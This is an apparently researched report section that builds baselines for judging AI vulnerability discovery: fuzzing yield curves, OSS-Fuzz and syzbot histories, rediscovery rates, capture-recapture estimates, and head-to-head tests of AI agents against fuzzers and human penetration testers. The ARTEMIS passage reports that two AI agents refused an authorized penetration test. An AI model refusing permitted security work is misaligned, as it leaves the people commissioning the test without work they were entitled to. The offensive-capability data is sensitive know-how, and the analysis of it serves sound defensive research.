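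AFL found no crashes all week. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the Good-Turing estimate is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a memory error. This limit applies only to inputs that AFL can generate from these samples through this harness. AFL also favours inputs that have recently led to new coverage, so its inputs aren't independent draws and coverage can rise suddenly. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of code lines. Böhme's formula forecast 71.7% five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

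Still, this is a better counterfactual baseline than a total of CPU-hours, because it estimates what the fuzzer would have found if it had kept running. If the estimate is close to zero and an AI system then finds ten bugs in the same code, the AI has almost certainly found bugs that the fuzzer would have missed even with more time. Like the plateaus fitted to CVE data, though, the estimate covers only one kind of search.

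### Why each further bug costs more

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs to study how extra computing power affects bug discovery. They found that each doubling of the number of machines adds about the same number of new bugs, so a linear increase in new bugs requires exponentially more machines. Finding the same bugs sooner requires far less extra computing power. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to make 166 of the fuzzing runs crash fell from almost six hours to under a minute.

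They explain this with a simple model. If p_i is the chance that a random input triggers bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

A fuzzer will probably find bug i once the number of inputs it has tried, n, is well above 1/p_i, where p_i is the chance that a single input triggers the bug. The discovery curve flattens because some bugs are vastly rarer than others, so the fuzzer eventually has only rare ones left to find, even though it works as well as it did at the start. In an invented example, a program has nine bugs. One input in 1,000 triggers the most common, and each bug after that is ten times rarer, down to one in 100 billion. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer should find five of them within about three hours and the sixth after about a day. The ninth would take about three years.

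Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by recording ordinary runs and dividing the times. This assumes that machines can share every discovery instantly, so real fuzzing would need more computing power. Returns on some programs were even poorer than the rule predicts. In a 90-day run on the XML library libxml2, however, growth unexpectedly picked up after slowing, so a flattened curve can rise again.

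The rule complicates comparisons between AI systems and fuzzers. In a hypothetical case from the paper, Google's fuzzers run on 25,000 machines and stop finding new bugs. Running them on 100 times as many machines for a month finds five. Finding five more would take another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. If an AI system found five new bugs in that code, the number would look small, but matching it by fuzzing could be extremely expensive. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs.

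Their rule assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Practitioners who commented on the paper pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can cut the computing needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) makes a similar point with a mathematical model, in which more creative approaches find more vulnerabilities even if they work more slowly.

### OSS-Fuzz: a burst, then a steady rate

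Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016. Developers supply the harnesses, and the service keeps rebuilding and fuzzing each project as its code changes. Shirai and colleagues examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects, most of which had one session a day. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which the fuzzers found a bug.

| Session after joining | Projects with a bug found |
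|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.2% |

A project was thus about 16 times as likely to have a bug found in its first session as in a typical later one. The difference in the number of bugs found was probably larger, because a project with ten bugs in its first session counts the same as a project with one.

New code accounts for much of the later rate. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues in which 77% of fuzzing bugs came from recent code changes. If that share holds for the later sessions, a rough calculation suggests that fuzzers find a bug in older code in only about 0.5% of those sessions, around a seventieth of the first-session rate.

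Later finds also come in bursts. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that many projects had long quiet spells broken by sudden runs of discoveries. One likely cause is a new harness. In *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019), most bugs appeared shortly after each harness started running. Harnesses generated automatically, without a language model, exposed about twenty times as many bugs as a single handwritten one.

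Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE record. Most of the others were probably not vulnerabilities, but about 3,700 were dangerous memory reads or writes, and only about 80 of the CVE records covered errors of that kind. They could find a link only if the CVE record cited the bug report, so they may have missed some. Even so, a background rate based on CVE records leaves out most of what fuzzers find. If an AI developer requests a CVE for each of its own finds, comparing its CVE count with that rate will greatly exaggerate its advantage.

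### syzbot: new abilities bring new bursts

Google has run syzbot, a fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, since 2017. Vyukov (2017), in *[RFC] syzbot process*, reported about 280 bugs in slightly under two months, or about five a day. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2019) give an average of three a day over the first two years. The early burst was milder than OSS-Fuzz's, perhaps because syzbot's underlying fuzzer, syzkaller, had existed since 2015 and people had already used it to find some of the easier bugs.

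The rate later rose above three a day. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024) gives 944 reports for January to August 2023 and 1,479 for the same months of 2024, or about four a day and then six. A mature fuzzer's rate can rise because its developers keep improving it, the kernel gains new code, or reporting rules change.

Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024), in *SyzRetrospector*, measured how much a fuzzer's abilities affect when it finds bugs. They rebuilt old versions of syzbot and the kernel to find the earliest day syzbot could have found each of 559 bugs. About 68% of the bugs had been out of its reach for a time. On average, a bug spent 331 days out of reach and then only 74 days within reach before syzbot found it.

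A memory leak in the nilfs filesystem entered the kernel in August 2014. Syzbot couldn't test nilfs until 20 September 2020, when syzbot's developers added descriptions that tell it how to use 20 filesystems. Before then, the billions of inputs it had run on the kernel provided no evidence about nilfs. Syzbot found the leak 57 days after the descriptions were added. New detectors can also let a fuzzer find bugs it previously couldn't. After syzbot gained a memory-leak detector in 2019, it reported 82 leaks in three months, in a kernel it had been fuzzing for about two years.

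The bugs in this sample also show how long old ones took to run out.

| Year found | Introduced before 2017 | Introduced the same year | All bugs in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40 | 57 | 105 |
| 2019 | 37 | 53 | 116 |
| 2020 | 42 | 63 | 165 |
| 2021 | 23 | 31 | 86 |
| 2022 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

The sample includes only fixed bugs, so the totals for recent years are too low and the shares are more reliable. Bugs from before 2017 fell from 38% of finds in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The number of these older bugs found each year peaked in 2020, when syzbot began to cover the filesystems, and dropped after work on new descriptions slowed. Bursey and colleagues conclude that syzbot had found most of the old bugs it could reach without major changes, and that the kernel probably still contained many others.

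### Which fuzzing rate to compare with an AI scan

New projects, harnesses, detectors and interface descriptions all led to bursts of finds, because each opened up a backlog like the ones AI tools found in Firefox and curl. But the first session found nothing in 64% of OSS-Fuzz projects, and a later tool found little in curl after others had searched it. A burst is therefore good evidence that a method reaches something new, but not that it is better than older methods were when they were new.

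Suppose an AI system runs once on each of 100 projects that have been in OSS-Fuzz for years and finds new bugs in 36. At the fuzzers' later rate, one session on each project would find bugs in about two, so the AI system's rate is 16 times as high. It is equal to the fuzzers' rate in their first sessions.

Comparing the AI system with the fuzzers' first sessions is a better way to judge how powerful the AI method is, because both are then being applied to a backlog of bugs for the first time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI system, since the fuzzers started on untouched code and the AI searched code they had already fuzzed. Matching the fuzzers' first-session results under those conditions would be impressive, but it would not mean the AI is 16 times as good as fuzzing.

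A maintainer deciding whether to add AI scans to existing fuzzing should use the later rate, because the alternative to an AI scan is another day of the same fuzzing. But the 16-fold advantage applies only to the first scan and, like Firefox's April total, can't be extrapolated to a whole year.

### Google's AI-written harnesses

In 2023, Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. The model drafts a harness, fixes compilation errors, runs it, corrects obvious mistakes and sorts through any crashes. By late 2024 these harnesses had reached more than 370,000 new lines of code in 272 projects, and Google reported that they had led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities.

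The affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One flaw, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google says the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it. Another was in cJSON, a small data-format library, in a function that already had a human-written harness, but the new harness used the function differently.

OSS-Fuzz had helped fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, or about 2,000 per 18 months, which is roughly how long the team had spent on AI harnesses. The 26 found with those harnesses are about 1% of the 18-month figure. The comparison is harsh, because the AI harnesses were working on what all the other harnesses had missed.

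The language model also only chose which code to test, while an ordinary fuzzer did the searching. The 2019 case study suggests that almost any large batch of new harnesses will find bugs. To measure what the model added, Google would have needed people or simpler generators to write harnesses for the same projects with the same budget.

Later systems automated more of the work. Google's Big Sleep agent was reporting previously unknown flaws by the end of 2024, and Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic's agents, for example, read the source code, identify possible flaws and run the program to check for them.

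### Anthropic's crash test

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete hijack, in which the attacker controls what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues report the results for three models.

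| Tier | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 to 175 | 595 in tiers 1 and 2 together |
| 2 | about 100 | |
| 3 | 1 | a handful in tiers 3 and 4 together |
| 4 | none reported | |
| 5 | none reported | 10 |

If each crash counts only in its highest tier, Mythos caused a little over twice as many crashes in the two lowest tiers as either older model. This increase is more relevant to bug finding than the more striking gap at tier 5, which mostly reflects skill at exploiting a flaw once the model has found it.

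The test compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether fuzzers or people would find fewer than 595 crashes from the same entry points. The OSS-Fuzz history gives only a rough sense of scale. One fuzzing session on each of 1,000 projects would find bugs in about 360 of them if all had just joined OSS-Fuzz, and in about 22 if all had been there for years. These figures count projects, whereas Anthropic counts entry points, and several entry points can lead to the same bug.

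Some of the crashes may also have been known already. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs they studied were still unfixed when they collected their data, and a model that triggers one of these has found nothing new. The ten hijacks are less likely to involve known bugs, since Anthropic describes those targets as fully patched.

A comparison with fuzzers would be fairly easy to add because OSS-Fuzz projects already have harnesses. Anthropic could run standard fuzzers on the same versions of the code, with the same budget, and count the distinct new bugs that the fuzzers and the AI each find. Fuzzers don't try to turn a crash into a hijack, so it would be fair to compare the AI with them on the number of bugs and with human experts on the higher tiers.

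## How often two searchers find the same vulnerability

If an AI system finds ten bugs that fuzzers missed, a person might have reported the same ten a month later. Past rediscovery rates help estimate how likely that is. If other searchers rediscover a tenth of known flaws within a year, then others would probably have found about a tenth of a new tool's bugs within a year anyway, provided they are similar kinds of flaws.

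Research on rediscovery began with a dispute over whether looking for vulnerabilities does any good. Rescorla argued that software contains so many vulnerabilities that a well-meaning researcher will rarely find one that an attacker would also have found, so publishing the researcher's finds would mostly help attackers. Ozment tested this argument by counting rediscoveries.

### Three studies of rediscovery

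Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credit outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities. In 14 cases he confirmed, from the reporters' own advisories or by email, that at least two people had found the flaw independently. He considered this an undercount. Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter, and it could only receive a second report while it was still working on the patch, which usually took less than three months.

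Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, applied the same idea to 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of High or Critical severity, in four programs. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw, and one of those parties could be the vendor's own staff or its fuzzers.

In their RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used much rarer data. A private group gave them details of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) that it had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public. For each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of exploits in the stock that stopped being zero-days because someone else had disclosed the flaw, then removed those exploits before the next year. The median annual share was 5.76%.

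| Study | Flaws | Found again | Share | Time allowed for a second find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, Microsoft | 182 | 14 | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | Until the patch |
| Same study, Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% | Until the patch |
| Same study, Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% | Until the patch |
| Same study, OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% | Until the patch |
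| Ablon and Bogart, private exploits | 207 | varies by year | 5.8% (median) | One year |

### Why the rates differ

The studies covered different kinds of flaws. Exploit developers keep flaws that are useful for breaking into systems, and they may look in different places from people who report bugs to vendors. Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe bugs but 28.1% of those one level down. The less severe bugs an AI system finds are therefore probably more likely to duplicate someone else's work than the more severe ones.

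The studies also allow different amounts of time for a second find. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so Chrome's 10.8% is in effect the share of flaws that someone found again before the patch. Herr and colleagues nevertheless compare it with RAND's yearly rate. Chrome's figure would correspond to about 37% a year if patches took three months and second finders kept arriving at a constant pace, but most came early. They had reported 6.9% of Chrome's flaws within a month and 9.5% within three months.

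OpenSSL's low rate may partly reflect fast patching, since someone connected with the project suggested that open-source projects may take only a week to patch a flaw. OpenSSL's records are also incomplete. They list only one finder for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found within days of each other.

Duplicate labels can also cause overcounting. The first version of the Chrome data included duplicates that Google's fuzzing system had generated or that one person had submitted repeatedly. Removing these and making other corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

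RAND's 5.7% figure drew more criticism. On the blog hboeck, Hanno Böck argues that nobody could calculate such a rate without seeing every flaw that every other group had found. The think tank BASIC considers the figure too low because it leaves out other parties working on the same platforms. Both are right that RAND could not detect a second finder who kept quiet, so 5.7% is a lower bound on rediscovery by anyone, including spies and criminals. This omission matters less for judging when a flaw would have become public and been fixed, because RAND measured public disclosure.

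A bigger problem for this purpose is that RAND's own data support a much higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimated how long 127 of the exploits would last before someone disclosed the flaw. Assuming a constant risk of disclosure, they got an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13.5% of flaws become public each year. The 5.76% figure is a median, so a few years with many disclosures hardly affect it. It also seems to include exploits of unknown status, which the lifetime estimate left out.

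The 13.5% rate falls within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android, so the two studies' findings are closer than they appear from the headline figures, although the studies measure different things. A range of roughly 6% to 20% a year is a reasonable summary of rediscovery before AI tools became common.

### From a yearly rate to an expected wait

A yearly rediscovery rate can be turned into an estimate of how long a flaw would have stayed hidden. The simplest method assumes that the chance of a second find stays the same every year and is the same for every flaw. If p is the chance of rediscovery within a year:

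λ = −ln(1 − p)

mean wait in years = 1 / λ

The mean wait is about 17 years at 5.7% a year (λ = 0.0587) and 4.5 years at 20%. The approximation 1/p gives 17.5 and 5 years, which is close enough for most purposes. The middle row of the table uses the rate implied by RAND's lifetime estimate.

| Chance per year | Mean wait | Time until half are found again | Found again within 90 days | Found again within 5 years |
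|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 17 years | 11.8 years | 1.4% | 25% |
| 13.5% | 6.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.5% | 52% |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.4% | 67% |

If an AI developer reports 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, it could use these rates to add that other searchers would probably have found between 6 and 20 of them within a year, and between 25 and 67 within five years. Readers could then estimate how much earlier the fixes came, which they can't do from the count alone.

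The mean wait can overstate the benefit of finding a flaw, since a flaw does no harm after developers replace the code containing it. RAND found that some flaws disappeared this way without anyone noticing them. If the code will be in use for only five more years, finding a flaw today removes an average of 4.3 years of exposure at the 5.7% rate and 3.0 years at the 20% rate. The choice of rate then affects the benefit much less than it affects the mean wait, which is 17 years at the lower rate and 4.5 years at the higher.

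The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong, because some flaws are far easier to find than others. In an invented example, half of a program's flaws have a 20% chance of rediscovery each year and the other half have a 1% chance. Searchers rediscover 10.5% of the flaws in the first year, which the formula converts into a mean wait of nine years. The true mean is about 52 years, because the hard flaws take about a century on average. RAND's data show a milder version of this pattern. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.5 years, but the next quarter took another 3.6 years to disappear.

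The share of flaws that others would find within one or five years is safer to report than the average time until someone else finds them, because the average depends heavily on the hardest flaws. Even a one-year estimate of that share is too high if the AI system mostly finds flaws harder than those in the rediscovery studies.

### Capture-recapture

The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of the total number of flaws. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post for the bug bounty company HackerOne, describe how the security analyst Dan Geer applied it to software about a decade ago. If two searchers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, then:

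estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Alice finds 30 vulnerabilities in a library and Bob, working separately, finds 20, including 10 that Alice also found. Bob found a third of what Alice found. If her vulnerabilities are typical, his 20 are a third of all those in the library, so the total is 60. Together they found 40 different vulnerabilities, which leaves an estimated 20 undiscovered.

The formula assumes that Bob is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not Alice found it, which is rarely true. Suppose a program has 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones, and each searcher finds 75% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Each finds 38 flaws, and they have about 23 in common, nearly all of them easy. This high overlap leads the formula to estimate a total of 63 flaws, though the program contains 200.

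Searching in different places causes the opposite error. Suppose the 200 flaws are split evenly between network code and file-handling code. Alice finds half of the network flaws and a tenth of the file-handling flaws, while Bob does the reverse. Each finds 60, with 10 in common, so the estimate is 360. If each had searched only their own half, they would have had no flaws in common and the formula would have given no answer.

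Two people using the same AI model are likely to resemble the first case, and a person and an AI system may resemble the second. Combining all AI reports on a project could therefore make the total number of flaws look small, while comparing the flaws AI found with those people found could make it look very large.

Aggarwal and Singh also describe a version for two searches in a row, where maintainers fix the first batch before the second search starts. If both searches find the same fraction of the flaws present, the estimate is:

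estimated total = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Two teams that find 80 and then 60 flaws give an estimate of 320 in total. For an AI system, Aggarwal and Singh use hypothetical finds of 800 and then 720, which gives 8,000. They conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always dense, but the 25-fold increase follows from the numbers they chose. The estimate is also very sensitive to the second count. If the second AI search had found 760 flaws, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000.

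### Duplicate reports among people using AI

In 2026, Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the Linux kernel's private security list, said that two people were now finding the same bug "on a daily basis", which had never happened before (Willison, 2026). The list received two or three reports a week around 2024, about ten a week in 2025, and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct.

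Other projects had similar experiences. In the April 2026 discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley, who works on the cloud software OpenStack, wondered whether it still made sense to keep AI-found flaws secret until a fix was ready (Stanley, 2026). Clemens Lang replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the secrecy period. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said the kernel was getting such duplicates "within just a few days" (Greg KH, 2026). Maintainers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS seemed to agree with Stanley, according to Coopersmith (2026).

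The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. This is a big change from the common practice of giving maintainers 90 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues point out that this practice assumes a second find is unlikely in the meantime, citing RAND's rate of 5.7% a year. At that rate, someone else would find only about one flaw in 70 within 90 days.

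None of these maintainers gives a rediscovery rate, but Tarreau's figures allow a rough guess. One duplicate a day among five to ten reports means that between a ninth and a quarter of the flaws had a second finder, probably within days. By comparison, Chrome's rate was 6.9% in a month. The old rates no longer apply to flaws reported to the kernel, though they may still hold for software that few people scan.

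Shared tools are one possible cause, but more searching could explain most of the change even if AI users were no more alike than earlier searchers. Duplicates rise much faster than reports, because a 20-fold increase in reports produces about 400 times as many possible pairs. With the same pool of flaws, one duplicate a day now would correspond to about one a year at the old volume, which a maintainer could easily remember as none at all.

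There are still signs that AI users concentrate on the same bugs. If 50 reports a week were drawn at random from a pool of equally findable flaws, one duplicate a day would imply a pool of fewer than 200. Yet recent kernel releases each fix nearly 2,000 CVEs, according to TechSpot (2026). Many of those are ordinary fixes that nobody would send to the security list, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people keep finding the easiest flaws. Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained about the duplication in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* adds that some people were reporting bugs that maintainers had fixed weeks earlier. Those reports show overlap, but they are weaker evidence of independent discovery because the fixes were already public.

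Overlap among AI searches is far from complete. The Mythos scan of curl missed nearly all the vulnerabilities that people using other tools soon found there. Different models, prompts and amounts of effort evidently lead to different finds. This counts against Jacob Bachmeyer's argument in the mailing-list discussion that any language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question.

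### What the overlaps mean for a human baseline

The overlap between AI discoveries and earlier human ones is harder to measure. Maintainers have usually fixed the flaws that people reported, so an AI system searching the current code can't find them again, even if it works exactly as people do. Benchmarks built from known flaws can show whether AI systems find what people found, but not whether people would have found the flaws that AI systems discover.

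The age of the flaws is some evidence that people would not have found them soon. At a 20% yearly rediscovery rate, only about one flaw in 90 would go unfound for 20 years, compared with nearly a third at 5.7%. A single 20-year-old flaw proves little, because a program that started with hundreds of flaws would still have a few after 20 years at either rate. But searchers reported severe flaws at least ten years old several times as often in late 2026 as in 2025. People had evidently been finding these flaws slowly, and the reason doesn't matter for estimating when they would have found the rest.

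If AI users often find the same flaws as each other but rarely the same ones as people working without AI, the two groups give very different baselines. Suppose an AI system finds 100 old flaws in a popular library. At RAND's rate, people working without AI would find about six of them within a year. If other AI users found half of the remaining flaws each month, they would find 94 within four months. The system's developer could fairly say that AI search led to most of the fixes years earlier, but its own system led to them only about six weeks earlier on average.

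Duplicates from 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what people would find on their own. A second report a few days later shows that the flaw would soon have been reported anyway, but the second finder may have used the same model. Counting that report as a human find would overstate the human baseline and understate the AI system's contribution. Studies from before AI tools became common avoid this problem, but they cover different flaws and less thorough searching. Current duplicates can help only when the second finder says how they found the flaw.

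### Flaws in private stockpiles

Public reports also don't show any overlap between the flaws AI finds and those people keep secret. Exploits like those in RAND's data last almost seven years on average, which is long enough for their owners to build up a large private collection.

The best-known evidence about such a stockpile comes from the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Herr and colleagues, the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, and others had already discovered one of them, which the vendor had patched. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on it because nobody outside the NSA knows how the five compare with the rest of its collection. The first version of their study also estimated that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a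 third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they withdrew that estimate for a similar reason.

Governments care about rediscovery rates because they have to choose between using a flaw and telling the vendor about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one. The duplicate finds in the kernel weaken that case for any flaw that AI tools can find. The owners of a stockpile could measure how far AI and secret human finds overlap by counting how many of their flaws AI users have reported since the start of 2026 and comparing the losses with those of earlier years.

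## Direct comparisons of AI systems, people and other tools

Rediscovery rates help estimate how soon someone else would have reported the bugs an AI system found. They can't provide a matched-effort baseline, which requires testing an AI system against a person or another tool on the same targets. Companies that sell AI security tools ran several of these tests.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), describes the final of August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched the programs for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A find counted if the system produced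 an input that triggered the flaw, for instance by crashing the program.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The winner, Team Atlanta, had the most valid proofs, with 43, so no single system found more than about two thirds of the flaws.

The contest had no human competitors and no team that relied on fuzzing alone. Cen Zhang and colleagues later added a fuzzing baseline by running ordinary fuzzers three times on the same programs, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness.

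| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzing alone found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the contest systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ordinary fuzzing could therefore have made about 32 of the 54 finds. The AI systems' advantage was largest in Java, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format that random changes break. It was also larger in challenges that narrowed the search by showing the systems a recent code change, which accounted for 15 of the 22 extra finds.

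The fuzzers ran only on harnesses that the researchers knew could reach a planted flaw, while the contest systems had to search everything. Several contest systems also broke down partway through, possibly because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that crashed on the third day was scored as if it could not find the remaining flaws.

DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task is easy to misread. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, defines it as the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a static analyser's alert or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, but they had only about 430 distinct correct results. Duplicates probably explain the difference, since one team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

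The total works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, including the cost of writing patches. Team Atlanta alone spent $103,300, or about $2,400 per valid proof. Fuzzing was much cheaper for the flaws it could reach. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, fuzzing every harness in every challenge under the researchers' test conditions would cost about $11,000, or $330 for each of the 34 flaws it found. It would therefore make sense to run the fuzzers first and pay for AI to look for the remaining flaws.

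The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Cen Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. If finding new flaws had been the contest's only purpose, each new flaw would have cost about $14,000 to find. The teams used models from 2025 and earlier, so the cost per flaw would probably be lower with current models.

### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne ranks the people who report flaws through its bug bounties. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses), entered its AI system as an ordinary participant. XBOW (2025) reports that its AI system reached first place in the United States and then, in August 2025, worldwide.

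XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes for most of the roughly 1,060 reports its AI system submitted to bug bounties. The targets were live websites and services, and the system had no access to their source code. The companies running the bounties judged the reports.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
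| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

The companies had accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49%, which doesn't fit the post's claim that they confirmed every submission. The share of technically correct reports was higher, because some of the "informative" reports described real flaws that bounty rules exclude.

The duplicates are the most useful of XBOW's results for a baseline. If they were all real flaws, someone else had already reported about a third of the valid flaws XBOW found (208 of 641). People and other tools were evidently finding many of the same flaws.

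First place is weaker evidence because the ranking doesn't account for effort. XBOW could scan thousands of sites at once, and the company built software to choose the most promising ones. Its staff reviewed every report before submission. The company gives no hours or costs, and nobody knows how long its human rivals worked. The result shows that XBOW could produce acceptable reports in large numbers, but not whether a skilled person would find more per hour or per dollar.

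### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, came much closer to a matched-effort baseline. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines, and ran AI agents on the same network, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They checked findings with the university's IT staff.

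| | Reports | Valid | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | |

The score gives more weight to severe and technically difficult findings. The better version of ARTEMIS came third when ranked only by the number of valid findings. GPT-5 did better inside ARTEMIS than inside Codex, so a weak result may reflect the surrounding software more than the model. Two other agents refused the task and a third stalled, so all three found nothing.

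People and ARTEMIS also missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it couldn't use a graphical interface. Every professional gave up on an old server because modern browsers would not load its login page, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it.

The evidence for the ranking is weak. Each version of ARTEMIS had one run, and Lin and colleagues say the sample was too small for proper statistical tests. The top professional had studied the network before the timed test began. Four of the researchers also have positions at Gray Swan AI, a security company, and OpenAI contributed funding. More important for bug-finding claims, many of the findings were weak passwords, outdated software and bad settings, and skill at finding these is a poor predictor of how many new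 flaws a system would find in the source code of curl.

### Timing experts on set tasks

In 2026, several groups timed security experts on fixed exercises and used the times to measure the difficulty of tasks AI can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study with ten professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Newer models have since replaced both. The length of tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

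AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same approach. It acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed, and that it has only a few human times for its six longest tasks. Those tasks matter most for judging the newest models.

An average over different tasks can also obscure the tasks on which people still do better. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI agent called CAI with people in hacking contests. On the reverse-engineering challenges (working out what a program does without its source code), CAI took nine minutes and people took 4.8 days, a ratio of 774. The human figure probably includes nights and breaks, which would inflate the ratio. People were faster at cryptography and at exploiting memory errors, the category closest to the flaws in Firefox and FFmpeg.

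People given AI tools are not necessarily a strong comparison group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, measured how much AI assistance helped people with attack tasks. Participants mostly struggled even with the assistance, and its benefit was not statistically significant. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that agents available by April 2026 put such attacks within reach of far more people, including those without special expertise. Comparing an autonomous agent with people who use AI badly would therefore make the agent look better than it should.

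### Small models and static analysers

After Anthropic announced Mythos, its competitor Aisle argued that far cheaper models could recover much of the published analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But Aisle had first isolated the relevant code for the models. This made the task much easier, because deciding where to look is a large part of the work in a large program.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested cheap models more systematically. The researchers all worked for or with Aisle, whose own analyser had found the benchmark's 95 flaws in eight open-source projects. Ten small or inexpensive models each searched the vulnerable versions four times. Another model judged the reports with their authorship hidden, and gave credit only for the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the known flaw.

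The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68%. The typical model found 31% of the flaws in C and 81% of those in JavaScript. Repeated searches helped a lot, and mixing models helped more. Twelve passes split among three low-cost models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best model found 65 for $128.

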